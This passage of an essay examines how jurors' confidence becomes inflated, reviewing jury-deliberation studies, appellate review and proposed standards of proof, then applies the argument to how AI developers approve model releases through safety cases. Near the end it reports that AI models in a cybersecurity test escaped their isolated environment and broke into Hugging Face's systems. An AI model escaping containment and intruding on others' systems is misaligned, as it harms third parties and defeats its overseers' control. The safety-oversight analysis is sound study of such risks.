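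Glöckner and Engel drastically changed the probabilities stated in the theft case while keeping the overall set of facts the same. Neither the conviction rate nor participants' estimates of the probability changed. Participants adjusted to the instruction but not to the strength of the evidence, even though the instruction is meant to make verdicts depend on that strength.

In a hypothetical set of 200 trials, 100 have strong evidence and 95 guilty defendants, while the other 100 have weaker evidence and 60 guilty defendants. Fact-finders who cannot tell the two kinds of case apart convict at the same rate in both, 44% under a lax instruction and 18% under a strict one.

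| | Lax instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 88 | 36 |
| Innocent people convicted | about 20 | about 8 |
| Innocent people as a share of those convicted | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Guilty people acquitted | about 87 | about 127 |

The strict instruction spares about 12 innocent people, which is a substantial benefit, but it also frees about 40 more guilty people. Those convicted are no more likely to be guilty than before. Of them, 22.5% are innocent, the same share as among all 200 defendants, so a court could have got the same result by choosing whom to convict at random.

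Real fact-finders do respond to changes in the evidence when more than a number changes. When Simon, Snow and Read varied the strength of the evidence in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, the proportion of guilty verdicts changed with it. But people seem unable to use a bare probability. For example, it is hard to know what to make of the fact that 1% of the cars in a region are of a certain type if you have never had to think about how common a type of car usually is.

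The working paper therefore recommends giving jurors more information to help them put such numbers in perspective. In the published article, Glöckner and Engel again urge reformers to make probabilities easier to evaluate, and to look for ways to reduce the side effects of coherence-based reasoning in general. Both proposals would change how jurors read the evidence without changing the wording of the standard.

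## Do jury deliberation and appeal correct an overconfident verdict?

Most of the people in these experiments decided alone. In an American criminal trial, twelve jurors usually have to agree on a conviction, so one juror's inflated confidence is not enough if another still has doubts. A convicted defendant can also ask an appeal court to rule that the evidence was too weak. Even if Simon is right about individual jurors, the whole process might therefore still stop most weak cases.

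### Twelve independent votes

In Schweizer's experiment, 62% of participants convicted Hans of taking the money. If each of twelve jurors independently had a 62% chance of voting guilty, the chance that all of them would do so is

0.62^12 ≈ 0.003,

or about 3 in 1,000. Unanimous acquittals would be rarer still, at about 9 in a million. Nearly every jury would hang, meaning that its members could not agree on a verdict.

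Real juries seldom hang. In *A Profile of Hung Juries*, Mott, Kauder and colleagues (2003) report that 71% of felony jury trials in 30 American counties ended in conviction, 19% in acquittal and 6% in a hung jury.

Part of the explanation is that some cases are stronger than others. Suppose that each juror has a 95% chance of voting guilty in half of all trials and a 29% chance in the other half. The average is still 62%, but all twelve would now vote guilty in about 27% of trials, nearly all of them in the stronger half.

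That does not help with a single case that divides people as Hans's did. If a court drew twelve jurors at random for his trial, their opinions before deliberation would be roughly independent, and almost no jury would start unanimous. But about 72% of juries would start with a majority for guilt. Whether the unanimity rule protects Hans therefore depends on how often majorities get minority jurors to change their votes.

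### The first ballot

Simon reports that in the 222 juries with detailed data, the side with more votes on the first ballot prevailed 94% of the time. Thirty-four of those juries began with an eleven-to-one split, and the lone juror never won the others over.

In a 1966 study of 225 trials in Chicago and Brooklyn, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the majority in a jury's first vote usually prevailed. Excluding hung juries, juries convicted 94% of the time when more than six jurors first voted guilty, and acquitted 97% of the time when fewer than six did. Of the ten juries that first split evenly, five convicted and five acquitted.

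The table gives conviction rates from three later field studies, again excluding hung juries. The last column applies each study's rates to a case in which 62% of people would convict.

| Study | 0–4 first votes for guilt | 5–7 votes | 8–12 votes | Convictions in the 62% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, 179 trials | 0% | 57% | 100% | 76% |
| Kentucky, 43 trials | 0% | 66% | 94% | 77% |
| Four large urban courts, over 300 trials | 4% | 82% | 94% | 85% |

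Kalven and Zeisel's figures also give 76%, so a jury that reached a verdict would be more likely to convict Hans than a single juror would. By the same figures, if only 38% of people would convict, about 22% of juries would. Deliberation magnifies whichever opinion is more common. It protects a defendant when only a few jurors are overconfident of guilt, but makes things worse when the same persuasive witness has made most of them overconfident.

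These calculations are rough, because they apply averages over many different trials to one imaginary case. Jurors also sometimes discuss the case before the first ballot. In *A Jury of One* (2009), Waters and Hans analysed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in the four urban courts, using data from the same project as Eisenberg and colleagues. About a fifth of the jurors said they began leaning towards one side only during deliberation, and 24% changed their minds during it. Some of these jurors may have been persuaded before the first ballot.

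Large majorities on the first vote occasionally fail to get their verdict, though how often is unclear. In *Hung Juries*, an introduction to the project's results, one of the researchers writes that juries acquitted in more than 12% of trials in which a large majority had first voted to convict. Waters and Hans put the conviction rate in such trials at 89%, which leaves at most 11% for acquittals and hung juries together. The 12% figure may include hung juries as well as acquittals.

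### Persuasion and pressure

Jurors change their votes partly because they learn from each other. One juror may remember testimony that another has forgotten, or explain an alibi in a way the other had not considered. This could counteract a coherence shift, because a juror who has come to see the alibi as obviously weak may hear a sensible person call it strong and realise that other readings are possible.

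In the research Simon reviews, deliberation brings modest gains. Mock jurors remember about two thirds of the relevant details of a trial, and in one study, groups' recall was only 3.4% better than individuals'. In a large simulation by the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth, only half of the jurors' references to legal issues were correct. When one juror changed another's understanding of the law, the change was as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

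Social pressure also changes votes. In the urban courts, three factors helped explain why some juries reached a verdict and others hung: whether jurors thought one another reasonable and open-minded, how much conflict there was, and whether one or two people dominated the discussion. Simon also reports that the jurors who change their minds tend to be the least confident, not the least accurate. If confidence is inflated, the jurors who have shifted furthest may therefore be the hardest to move and the most persuasive.

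Waters and Hans asked jurors what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". Depending on how the researchers counted, between 38% and 54% of juries had at least one member who would have decided differently from the group. Among 167 jurors who would have acquitted while the majority favoured conviction, 59 held out and hung the jury, and the other 108 went along with the majority. Some of the 108 may have thought the question was about their opinion before deliberation, and deliberation may have persuaded them. Any who understood it correctly voted to convict defendants they would have acquitted on their own, so a unanimous guilty verdict from their juries did not mean that every juror was sure.

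Some evidence suggests that arguments sway jurors more than the size of the majority does. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of research on deliberating groups, describes an experiment with juries that began with a two-thirds majority. In some of them, two members of the majority argued for the opposite verdict. Jurors changed their minds in line with the number of arguments for each verdict, not the original split. Majorities may usually win because they have more people to think of arguments. This is more reassuring than conformity, but the arguments still aren't necessarily independent, because if eight jurors have all reinterpreted the evidence to fit guilt, all eight will supply reasons for guilt.

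Deliberation seems to correct biases best when the case is weak. In a 1999 study described by Devine and colleagues, mock jurors read damaging publicity about a defendant before the trial. Deliberation almost eliminated its effect when the prosecution's case was weak, but increased it when the case was moderately strong. If confidence inflation behaves the same way, juries will acquit in the weakest cases but still convict in some that fall slightly short of the standard of proof.

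### Confidence after the discussion

Simon summarises a large body of research showing that group discussion strengthens the position people were already leaning towards and usually raises their confidence. Mock jurors who deliberate become more confident about the strength of the evidence and about their memories, including false ones.

Two experiments on detecting lies show that groups can be much more confident than accurate. Discussion raised accuracy from 56% to 60% in one experiment and from 51.5% to 53% in the other, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. One of the two research teams also measured confidence, which rose from 81% before discussion to 89% after it, though groups in both experiments were still wrong at least 40% of the time.

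Some increase in confidence would be justified if the other jurors had reached their opinions independently. A doctor should be more confident in a diagnosis after a colleague examines the patient separately and agrees. But jurors have all heard the same witnesses in the same order, so they may share the same mistake, and a juror who yields to pressure adds no information.

Simon argues that this polarisation can produce convictions, because a juror who leans only moderately towards guilt may leave the discussion sure enough to convict. His argument depends on the group leaning towards guilt. In a group that leans the other way, discussion could just as well make a confident juror unwilling to convict.

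### Does deliberation favour acquittal?

Deliberation might offset some of the inflated confidence if it gives jurors who favour acquittal an advantage. In 1988, Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr combined 12 studies, mostly of mock juries, and found that two-thirds majorities for acquittal got their verdict 94% of the time, compared with 67% for two-thirds majorities for conviction. The standard of proof should produce this advantage, because a juror arguing for acquittal needs only to show that a doubt is reasonable, while her opponents have to remove it.

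Devine and colleagues' larger collection of results, also mostly from mock juries, contains 17 twelve-person juries that began with eight votes to four for guilt. Five convicted, three acquitted and nine hung. In the case where 62% of people would convict, the collection's rates give roughly 27% convictions, 23% acquittals and 50% hung juries. This is far more protection than the field studies suggest, but several of the rates are based on a few dozen juries at most.

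The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019) also found that support for a guilty verdict fell during deliberation. Researchers showed one of two filmed trials to 64 mock juries with 863 members. Before deliberation 33% of jurors favoured a guilty verdict, and afterwards 26% did. Since 51 of the juries began with a majority for acquittal, jurors may simply have moved towards the majority. Juries that had to be unanimous, or nearly so, provide better evidence. Of the six that began with a majority for guilt, one convicted and five hung. Of the 25 that began with a majority for acquittal, 24 acquitted and one hung. However, six juries is a very small sample, and all of them had at most 90 minutes to agree.

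The unanimity requirement seems to have caused much of the shift. Support for guilt fell from 33% to 20% among jurors who had to be unanimous, but stayed at 32% among those who could decide by a simple majority. Scottish juries used the simple majority rule at the time, so eight votes out of fifteen were enough to convict. In the 62% case, 83% of fifteen-person juries would have had at least eight guilty votes before deliberating.

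Field researchers have found less leniency, or none. Devine, Olafson and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining Jury Verdicts*, studied 79 criminal trials in Indiana. Of the juries without a two-thirds majority on the first ballot, 75% convicted. Waters and Hans found that large majorities for conviction got their verdict 89% of the time, and large majorities for acquittal 87%. However, outnumbered jurors who favored acquittal hung the jury 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for outnumbered jurors who favored conviction.

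Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argue that the way the field researchers coded their data hid some of the leniency. After correcting for this in three studies, they found that jurors favouring acquittal had an advantage, though a smaller one than in the laboratory. They suggest that real trials are usually less evenly balanced than the cases researchers invent. Close first ballots were rare among Simon's 222 juries. One jury began with five votes for guilt and four juries began with six, which is too few to settle the question.

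Deliberation probably favors acquittal slightly, especially where a few jurors are willing to hang the jury. Simon notes that this would help guilty and innocent defendants alike. Like a stricter standard of proof, it makes conviction harder without making anyone better at evaluating the evidence.

### What an appeal court reviews

Under the test the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), appeal judges ask whether "any rational trier of fact" could have found every element of the crime proved beyond a reasonable doubt. They do not decide whether the jurors were right, or as sure as they should have been. They must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, so where witnesses conflict, they assume that the jury believed the ones who support the verdict. The test defers to the jurors, who watched the witnesses testify, but it should still overturn convictions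 where an element of the crime has no real evidence behind it.

But resolving every dispute in favour of the verdict also carries the coherence shift into the review. In the morning, the woman with the dented car rated the evidence in a way that supported a 60% probability that the neighbour was responsible. By evening, her ratings of the same evidence supported 90%. An appeal judge who resolved every dispute in favour of her conclusion would start from the evening ratings, or from even more damning ones. On those ratings, a rational person could well find the neighbour responsible. The judge would have no reason to discover that the same evidence had looked much weaker before the woman made up her mind.

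The law professor Brandon Garrett studied the appeals of the first 250 people in the United States exonerated by DNA evidence. According to Simon, courts wrote decisions in 165 of these cases. Sixty-nine of the defendants argued that the evidence against them was insufficient. One succeeded, but a later court reversed that decision. In about half of the cases, judges referred to the evidence of guilt without apparent doubt, and occasionally called it "overwhelming".

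That record probably makes appeals look worse than they are. An American defendant who wins on insufficient evidence generally cannot be tried again, so he has little reason to seek a DNA test and seldom appears on a list of DNA exonerations. Inflated confidence may also have played no part in many of the convictions. If an honest witness confidently picks out the wrong man, even a juror who weighs the testimony sensibly may convict him.

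Garrett also matched each exonerated person with a randomly chosen person who was convicted of the same crime in the same state and year and had not been cleared by DNA testing. In cases without a death sentence, courts had granted some form of relief to 9% of the exonerated and 10% of the others. The exonerated are again a selected group, but there is no sign in this comparison that judges could identify the innocent from the trial record.

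Prisoners can later ask a federal court to review their detention through habeas corpus. In a study of almost 2,400 habeas proceedings from 2003 and 2004, federal courts granted relief in 0.4% of the non-capital cases, mostly because of legal errors. Simon wants reviewing courts to take a fresh look at the evidence when a prisoner makes a substantial showing of innocence. That would help someone with a new DNA result, but a person convicted in a weak case may have only the evidence that jurors already accepted as proof.

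## Should a standard of proof rest on confidence at all?

Jurors decide by asking how sure they are, and appeal judges largely accept the reading of the evidence that made the jurors sure. One remedy would be to stop basing the standard of proof on confidence. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several replacements for "firmly convinced", mostly for reasons that have little to do with coherence shifts. The question here is whether any of them would stop inflated confidence from passing as proof.

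### Laudan's objection

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan thought courts had the relation between proof and confidence backwards. In medicine or mathematics, investigators use a standard of proof to judge when the evidence justifies a conclusion, and their confidence should follow from that judgment. A criminal court treats guilt as proved once the jurors are confident enough, whatever made them confident. In *Is Reasonable Doubt Reasonable?* (2004), Laudan wrote that the criminal standard "confuses mere strength of belief (which may be wildly irrational) with warranted belief".

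Laudan also complained that the same evidence may convince one judge but not another, so a defendant's fate depends on who tries him. The Quest students, for example, split almost evenly over the same file.

His alternative was to write rules about the evidence. *Dudas razonables. Sobre la concepción de estándar de prueba de Larry Laudan* (Coloma Correa, Lira Rodríguez and Sandoval Ayala, 2025) reproduces two that he suggested in 2005. Under the first, the fact-finder convicts if there is credible evidence of guilt that would be hard to explain if the defendant were innocent, and no credible evidence of innocence that would be very hard to explain if the defendant were guilty. Under the second, she convicts if the prosecution's story is plausible and she cannot imagine a plausible story in which the defendant is innocent. Under both rules, she otherwise acquits.

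To apply the first rule to the case of the stolen money, a juror has to decide whether Silvia is credible and whether her sighting of Hans at the school would be very hard to explain if he were the thief. A juror who leans towards guilt may think three minutes is long enough to change clothes, while one who leans towards acquittal may find that absurd. So the rule depends on the kind of rating that shifts with the verdict.

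Coloma and colleagues make a similar criticism without mentioning coherence shifts. They argue that "credible", "plausible" and "hard to explain" are all matters of degree, so the fact-finder still has to judge how much is enough. They also argue that a subjective standard is still a standard, because a standard is whatever makes decisions consistent. They cite a figure that Laudan took from Kalven and Zeisel, showing that judges agreed with about 80% of juries' acquittals.

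That figure looks optimistic beside the results from the four urban courts that Eisenberg and colleagues studied. Juries there acquitted in 84 of the 275 trials with full data, and the judge would have convicted in at least 33 of those 84. Agreement is also a poor test of proof, because jurors misled by the same persuasive witness will agree with one another.

Laudan's own distinction between false and invalid verdicts shows where his rules fall short. Diego Dei Vecchi explains in *Laudan’s Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* that Laudan called a verdict false if it is wrong about what happened, and invalid if the evidence did not justify it under the standard. A fact-finder can reach an invalid verdict by mistaking how high the standard is or by giving an item of evidence the wrong weight. New wording can correct the first mistake, but confidence inflation is the second,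 and Laudan's rules leave the weighing to the same person as before. They would still stop a juror who feels certain but cannot point to any evidence.

### Comparing the two sides' stories

The evidence scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think fact-finders mainly compare explanations. Pardo and Allen (2007) argued that proof at trial works by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the account that would best explain the evidence. They now call their theory relative plausibility. In the version Pardo (2026) sets out in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, the side with the better explanation wins a civil case. A prosecutor needs more than that, because a plausible defence explanation can raise a reasonable doubt even if the prosecution's explanation is better.

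Allen and Pardo present this chiefly as a description of American practice, and other scholars dispute it. Ho (2019), in *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, questions whether proof is comparative at all. Nance (2019), in *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, values it as an account of how people draw inferences but finds it incomplete. Laudan pointed out that the best available explanation may still fall short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Tuzet (2019), in *Abduction, IBE and standards of proof*, replies that the fact-finder need only check whether the best explanation meets the standard. That answer is fair, but it again raises the question of how much better the explanation must be.

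The philosopher Paul Thagard suggests that a conviction should require guilt to be substantially more plausible than innocence. Coherence shifts widen this gap in plausibility, so they affect his standard too, even though it sounds more objective than asking how sure a juror feels.

For the woman with the dented car, her neighbour's guilt was 1.5 times as probable as his innocence on her morning ratings and nine times as probable on her evening ratings. If "substantially" means five times, the case against him fails in the morning and succeeds in the evening on the same three items. When she decides that her friend is vague about dates, she weakens the best support for the innocent story. The guilty story then looks better, which gives her more reason to doubt the friend.

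A small change can move the gap between the two sides. In Simon and Read's network for the case of the student accused of cheating, swapping one irrelevant fact for another put the other side ahead.

Thagard's theory has a particular problem here because he defines coherence as constraint satisfaction. If a fact-finder measures plausibility by letting her beliefs settle, the same process distorts the measurement. His principles limit this distortion by giving reports of observations some acceptability of their own. But Dahlman and Mackor (2019) note in *Coherence and probability in legal evidence* that he does not say how much weight each constraint should have.

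Dan Simon tends to agree with Allen and Pardo that relative plausibility best describes legal proof. But in *Thin empirics* he warns that they ignore the effects of judging evidence as a whole. Judging it this way, he writes, can "inflate a hesitant fact-finder's confidence up to a firm conviction" and let information that was never in evidence change how a juror sees the actual evidence.

### Amaya's conditions

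The legal philosopher Amalia Amaya accepts that people inflate some explanations and deflate others to make their beliefs fit together, but still defends coherence as a norm. As Dahlman and Mackor describe her method, the fact-finder assembles the evidence and the possible hypotheses, sets out several rival theories, and improves each one by adding, removing or reinterpreting elements. The fact-finder then picks the most coherent theory, provided it meets the legal standard.

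Coherence shifts involve reinterpretation, so Amaya's account depends on the conditions she attaches. She gives hypotheses compatible with innocence some initial acceptability and requires the fact-finder to look actively for alternatives. In *Justification, Coherence, and Epistemic Responsibility in Legal Fact-Finding* (2012), she adds that a hypothesis is justified only if an epistemically responsible fact-finder, meaning one with intellectual virtues, might have accepted it for its coherence in similar circumstances. She offers this last condition as the answer to coherence bias.

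The condition concerns what a responsible person could have concluded, so Amaya allows that a verdict can be justified even if the juror reached it irresponsibly. That gives a reviewer a useful question to ask, but it is of little help to the juror, who will usually believe she is being responsible. The condition is also permissive. In the Quest case, responsible people might well have accepted either side's story, so either verdict could meet it.

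The duty to look for alternatives is more practical. The Dutch psychologist Peter van Koppen makes it more specific by telling fact-finders to construct rival scenarios and look for facts that one explains and another does not. Dahlman and Mackor think Amaya puts too little emphasis on trying to prove a theory wrong.

The experiments give such exercises only mixed support. Writing down the other side's objections did not help Carbone's mock jurors, but Schweizer's two groups largely agreed once they had to rate each item under opposite assumptions. Imagining that the rival story is true may help more than just criticising the evidence for one's own.

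### Calculating the probability

One proposal, suggested by Schweizer's method, is to compare the computed probability with a threshold and leave the overall impression out of the verdict. Unlike the earlier proposals, this one addresses the coherence shift directly, because the fact-finder's likelihoods stay fixed.

Laudan also rejected probabilistic standards. According to *Laudan's Error*, he doubted that jurors could reliably assign probabilities to one-off events, and he thought the numbers would be just as subjective as a feeling. Schweizer's erratic answers support his doubt about reliability. His objection about subjectivity is only partly right, since giving each item a separate number at least lets two jurors find out which item they disagree about.

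The starting probability is another subjective number. *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors* proposes that fact-finders acquit if doubt would persist from at least one reasonable starting point. Suppose one reasonable person starts from a 1 in 8 chance of guilt, because eight people had access to the safe, and another starts from 1 in 100. If the evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of 70, the odds of guilt become 70 to 7 for the first person and 70 to 99 for the second.

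| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1 in 8 | Starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70, as the evidence warrants | 91% | 41% |
| 4,900, if the fact-finder squares it | 99.9% | 98% |

If the evidence is given the ratio it warrants, the court acquits under a 90% standard, because confidence stays below 90% from the lower starting point. If a coherence shift has squared that ratio, confidence reaches the standard from both starting points and the court convicts. The test protects a defendant against a juror who assumed too much at the outset, but not against one who has come to overrate the evidence.

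### What might be missing

Some scholars would require a juror's belief in guilt to be robust as well as strong. Jellema (2023), in *Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown*, distinguishes two senses of robustness.

One possible requirement for proof is that new information should not easily change the belief. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and someone who has seen it land on heads in about half of ninety tosses may both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%. If the coin then lands on heads nine times in a row, the first person should start to suspect a bias, while the second has little reason to change her mind.

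Jellema rejects this idea as a requirement for conviction, partly because good investigation can make beliefs less stable. If detectives first know that the defendant was at the scene sometime between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and then narrow this to between 9 and 9.15 a.m., their theory becomes more detailed, but a later discovery can more easily refute it.

Coherence shifts provide another reason to reject a test of stability. A juror who has settled on a verdict holds a very stable belief, because she reinterprets any evidence that might disturb it. Kahan's imaginary fact-finder even took defence evidence as a sign of guilt. A stability test would therefore favour the most inflated beliefs.

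Jellema defends the view that guilt is proved only if the fact-finder can be sufficiently certain that she has missed nothing that points to innocence, whether a piece of evidence, another explanation, or an argument against her own conclusion. In the theft case, she would have to ask why nobody called the sister-in-law. Jellema also recommends detailed hypotheses, because they expose inconsistencies that a vague story hides. A juror who has to write out Hans's evening minute by minute must fit in the drive and the change of clothes.

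This would catch some weak cases that feel strong. However, a juror whose ratings have shifted may have considered all the evidence and still given Silvia's testimony too little weight. She may even treat the gap in the evidence as further proof, as Schweizer's participants did when they counted the sister-in-law's absence against Hans.

In *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, Gardiner would replace numerical thresholds with a requirement that the evidence rule out the relevant ways the verdict could be wrong. For Hans, these might include the technician mistaking a colleague for him and the car belonging to somebody else. Listing the possibilities makes them harder to forget, but the fact-finder still decides when she has ruled each one out, and that decision can shift too.

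### A standard that moves, and a standard left undefined

Scurich recasts reasonable doubt as a "relative construct". In his account, jurors hear the evidence and then ask whether the remaining doubt is reasonable, rather than arriving with a fixed trade-off between false convictions and false acquittals.

This fits his finding that jurors' thresholds fall as incriminating evidence comes in, but adopting it as a rule would make the problem of coherence shifts worse. If an incriminating item raises a juror's estimate of guilt by ten points and lowers her threshold by ten, it closes a gap of twenty points between them. Lowering the threshold this way violates decision theory, because how bad it is to convict an innocent person does not depend on how likely the defendant is to be innocent.

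A threshold could also vary for other reasons, such as the harm each kind of error would do in a particular case. Picinali (2013), in *Two meanings of 'reasonableness'*, rejects such a sliding scale, arguing that it does not fit the concept of reasonableness. A fixed standard would at least remove one of the two movements Scurich found, if jurors could hold to it.

American courts disagree about whether to tell jurors what the standard means. Contarino (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, imagines a killing on a bridge between Maryland and Washington, D.C. A Maryland judge would have to closely follow a model instruction, which compares the required proof to what would make jurors act "without reservation" in an important matter of their own. D.C. courts discourage defining the standard. In one D.C. case, the jurors asked for a clearer and simpler explanation, and the judge repeated the one they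 had already heard.

In *United States v. Alt* (2023), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, barred both judges and lawyers from defining "reasonable doubt" for jurors. According to *Definite Convictions* (Buisman, 2024), no other federal circuit has such a ban. An earlier Seventh Circuit opinion had compared defining the phrase to "playing with fire", and judges who prefer to leave it undefined fear that an explanation will mislead jurors more than the phrase alone does. The Supreme Court held in *Victor v. Nebraska* that the Constitution neither requires nor forbids a definition.

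Leaving the standard of proof undefined seems to lower the threshold for conviction. Buisman cites a study in which people without a definition were willing to convict at 68% certainty. Contarino reports studies suggesting that juries without a definition think the burden is only about half as heavy as judges do. In two surveys he cites, from 1981 and from 2007 to 2012, judges put the burden at about 90% on average. The estimates for jurors are too far apart to settle on a figure, but both are well below the judges'.

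Suppose a good definition raises jurors' threshold from 68% to 90%. If their confidence is accurate, the weakest case that leads to conviction rises by the same amount. If they double the log-odds, as in the earlier illustration, it rises from 59% to 75%. That would be a large improvement and is a good argument against the Seventh Circuit's ban, but jurors would still convict in cases well short of 90%.

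### Reasons that others can check

These proposals share a difficulty. Even if a standard concerns only the evidence, a fact-finder's reading of that evidence may have shifted by the time she applies it. Pardo distinguishes whether a fact-finder is persuaded from whether she ought to be. But a juror can judge whether she ought to be persuaded only from the evidence as it now appears to her, and if her reading has shifted, the evidence will seem to her to justify her confidence.

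A good reply is that a standard about evidence lets other people examine the argument for a verdict, whereas they cannot inspect a judge's feeling of certainty. The Spanish jurist Igartua Salaverría defends reasonable doubt itself on this basis. Spanish judges and juries must justify their verdicts, and he argues that others can check only what is made public. Laudan answered that making judges justify a decision is pointless when the meaning of the standard is unclear.

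Dei Vecchi takes a position between them in *Laudan's Error*. He reads reasonable doubt as an instruction to assess the evidence rationally and then decide whether it is good enough to convict. He argues that other people can check the assessment, even if deciding what is enough remains a practical judgment. Coloma and colleagues add that a duty to give reasons restrains a judge under a subjective standard as well as an objective one. They seem right about this, which means that the protection comes more from the duty to give reasons than from the wording of the standard.

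How well written reasons work as a check depends on which rating has shifted. If the woman with the dented car had to write down her reasons, she might write that the friend must be mistaken because the neighbour did it, and that the neighbour probably did it because the friend is mistaken. A reader would notice that this is circular, and could also find out whether florists usually deal in cash. But if she wrote that the friend had sounded vague, a reader who had not been there could not tell whether he had.

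She would also be writing after she had made up her mind, when the evidence seemed to fit together best, so her reasons might look stronger than they were. Perhaps a reviewer should be suspicious if unrelated questions all come out in favour of the same side, as they tended to in the Quest experiment. American jurors normally give no reasons for a guilty verdict, so an appeal judge has the trial record but little indication of how they interpreted it.

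## Could the same thing happen when people approve an AI system?

A company that has built a powerful AI model has to judge whether it is safe enough to release, usually on mixed evidence. In testing, the model may have refused nearly every dangerous request but answered a few that testers had disguised. Unlike American jurors, the people who make this judgment generally have to write down their reasons. The fullest way to do so is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write safety cases in aviation and nuclear power.

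If the people approving an AI system reinterpret the evidence to fit the decision they are leaning towards, a company could release a dangerous model in good faith, with a well-argued document to support the decision.

### What the developers require

The main published rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version). All three companies state the standard in words, without saying how probable it must be that a model is safe.

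| Developer | Standard | Who must be convinced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reviewers are "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An internal advisory group, then the chief executive or a delegate |
| Anthropic | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | Anthropic itself, with outside reviewers for some reports |
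| Google DeepMind | A safety case that staff have reduced the risk to a manageable level | An internal governance body |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group reads a report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive makes the final decision and can do so without the group, but the board can reverse that decision.

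OpenAI does use numbers for other purposes. For some automated tests, it sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have become dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as severe harm. These figures define how large a harm reviewers should worry about, but not how sure they must be that it won't happen. The standard for that is that the remaining risk must be "within acceptable levels". Under both documents, reviewers decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability by a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Schweizer blamed this kind of evaluation for hiding uncertainty in the case of the stolen money.

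OpenAI tightened its process in 2026, after models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the company described its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Full safety cases are still a goal, which it called an "aspirational north star".

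OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

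Anthropic's "strong argument" is a recommendation to the whole industry. The company expects to meet parts of it but will not commit to following it alone, because it fears that a developer who paused while others carried on would leave AI development to the least careful developers. It explains in its own risk reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

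Anthropic used to rule out a dangerous capability before treating a model as safe without extra measures. In February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026). It also published a separate report on sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone. Inflated confidence is most harmful in cases near the threshold, and according to Anthropic, its models were getting closer to this one.

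### Adding up the doubts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how sure someone should be of a safety case as a whole. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. An assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound, then gives each of the lowest claims a probability based on the evidence for it, and works upwards.

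Their example is a case that a model poses no unacceptable risk of helping hackers. One branch concerns new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so this branch relies on the developer noticing a new kind of attack after release and taking the model offline within seven days. Three claims support it, among them that monitoring would spot the attack in time. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues give the three claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. If the claims are independent and all three must be true, the assessor can multiply:

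0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43.

There are also four "side-claims", which are assumptions, for example that the evidence is relevant to the claim above it. Including them lowers the result to about 0.2.

The other calculation is called the sum of doubts. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability, and the assessor subtracts all the doubts from 1. The three main claims alone leave

1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3.

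With the side-claims, the doubts add up to more than 1, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is 0. Barrett and colleagues write that both calculations assume independent claims. Only the multiplication needs that assumption, because the chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. Adding the doubts therefore gives a valid minimum however the claims are related, provided the separate probabilities are right.

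By either calculation, the assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts to reach 95% for this one branch. Barrett and colleagues think that would be extremely difficult. A complete safety case has many more parts, and 95% might easily be too low for a catastrophic risk.

Such demanding arithmetic protects against overconfidence only if the separate probabilities aren't inflated. The next table shows what happens if reviewers inflate them by doubling the log-odds of each of the seven parts, as jurors with a *k* of 2 did in the earlier illustration.

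| Each part is worth | The whole is worth | Each part feels like | The whole comes out at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 32% | 97.0% | 81% |
| 90% | 48% | 98.8% | 92% |
| 92.1% | 56% | 99.3% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 99.7% | 98% |

A safety case that justifies only 56% confidence would meet a 95% standard. When jurors inflated a single overall judgment by the same amount, a case had to justify at least 81% confidence to pass. Dividing the argument lets a weaker case pass here because the inflation is applied seven times. But Schweizer's participants seem to have weighed the evidence more evenly when they rated items separately, so reviewers who work claim by claim may inflate each one less. Nobody knows whether that reduction would outweigh the effect of repeating the inflation.

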